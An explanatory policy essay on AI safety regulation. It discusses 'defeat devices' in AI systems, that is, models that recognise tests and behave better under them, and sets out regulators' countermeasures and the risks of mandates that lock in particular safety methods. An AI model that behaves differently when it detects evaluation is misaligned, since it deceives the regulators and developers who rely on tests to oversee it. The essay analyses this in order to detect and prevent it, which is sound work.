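Under a mandate, companies can learn to pass a test cheaply without making anyone safer. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares this to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which software recognized an emissions test and made the engine run more cleanly until it was over. Under Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if it can tell testing from normal use, secretly changes its behavior, and scores better in testing as a result.

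Developers can, deliberately or carelessly, make a model do better on a test than in ordinary use. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking, where it briefly placed second, but released a different version to the public. Ferrara argues that training alone can also make a model behave differently when tested. In research he cites, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from ordinary use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could therefore pass a safety test in good faith with a model that behaves worse afterwards.

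A gap between a technique's performance in tests and in real use would distort any learning curve. Suppose a technique's overhead falls from 20 to 12.5 percent, but it blocks only half as many attacks in real use as in the test. Its overhead per attack stopped is then the same as that of a technique that performs as tested and has an overhead of 25 percent. The published figures would show progress even though the overhead for the same real protection had risen.

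Checking performance in normal use can catch products that behave well only when tested. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and China used chimney instruments to check whether plants were running their scrubbers. For AI, Ferrara proposes changing one feature of a test at a time, such as its format or signs that someone is watching, to see whether the model's behavior changes. Regulators could also examine samples of real user traffic, although that raises privacy problems that monitoring a chimney doesn't. Ferrara expects that some models may eventually learn to detect these checks, so regulators would have to keep revising them.

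### Locking in a weak method

A mandate can also commit an industry to the wrong technique. Lyons (2025), in *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership*, argues against laws that dictate how developers build AI. He points to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision to let Sony keep selling its video recorder, which had substantial lawful uses even though many people used it to infringe copyright.

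Anthropic's classifiers are a more direct example. In early 2025, a regulator might reasonably have required the original two-classifier design, which was the best documented. But that rule would have prohibited the much cheaper design that appeared a year later and used a probe. Developers would still have to run the expensive design, and researchers would have little reason to look for a better one.

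A performance standard leaves the choice of method open, but it can still discourage work on partial solutions, as the 1979 standard did with coal washing. An AI standard based only on blocking attacks might similarly draw effort away from methods that make the model itself less dangerous.

The standard also has to keep up with the technology. Winter and Bullock describe a California bill, SB 1047, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new law, whereas an agency could have updated its own definition much faster. Taylor and colleagues suggested reviewing pollution standards about every five years, but Anthropic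 replaced its classifier design in one year.
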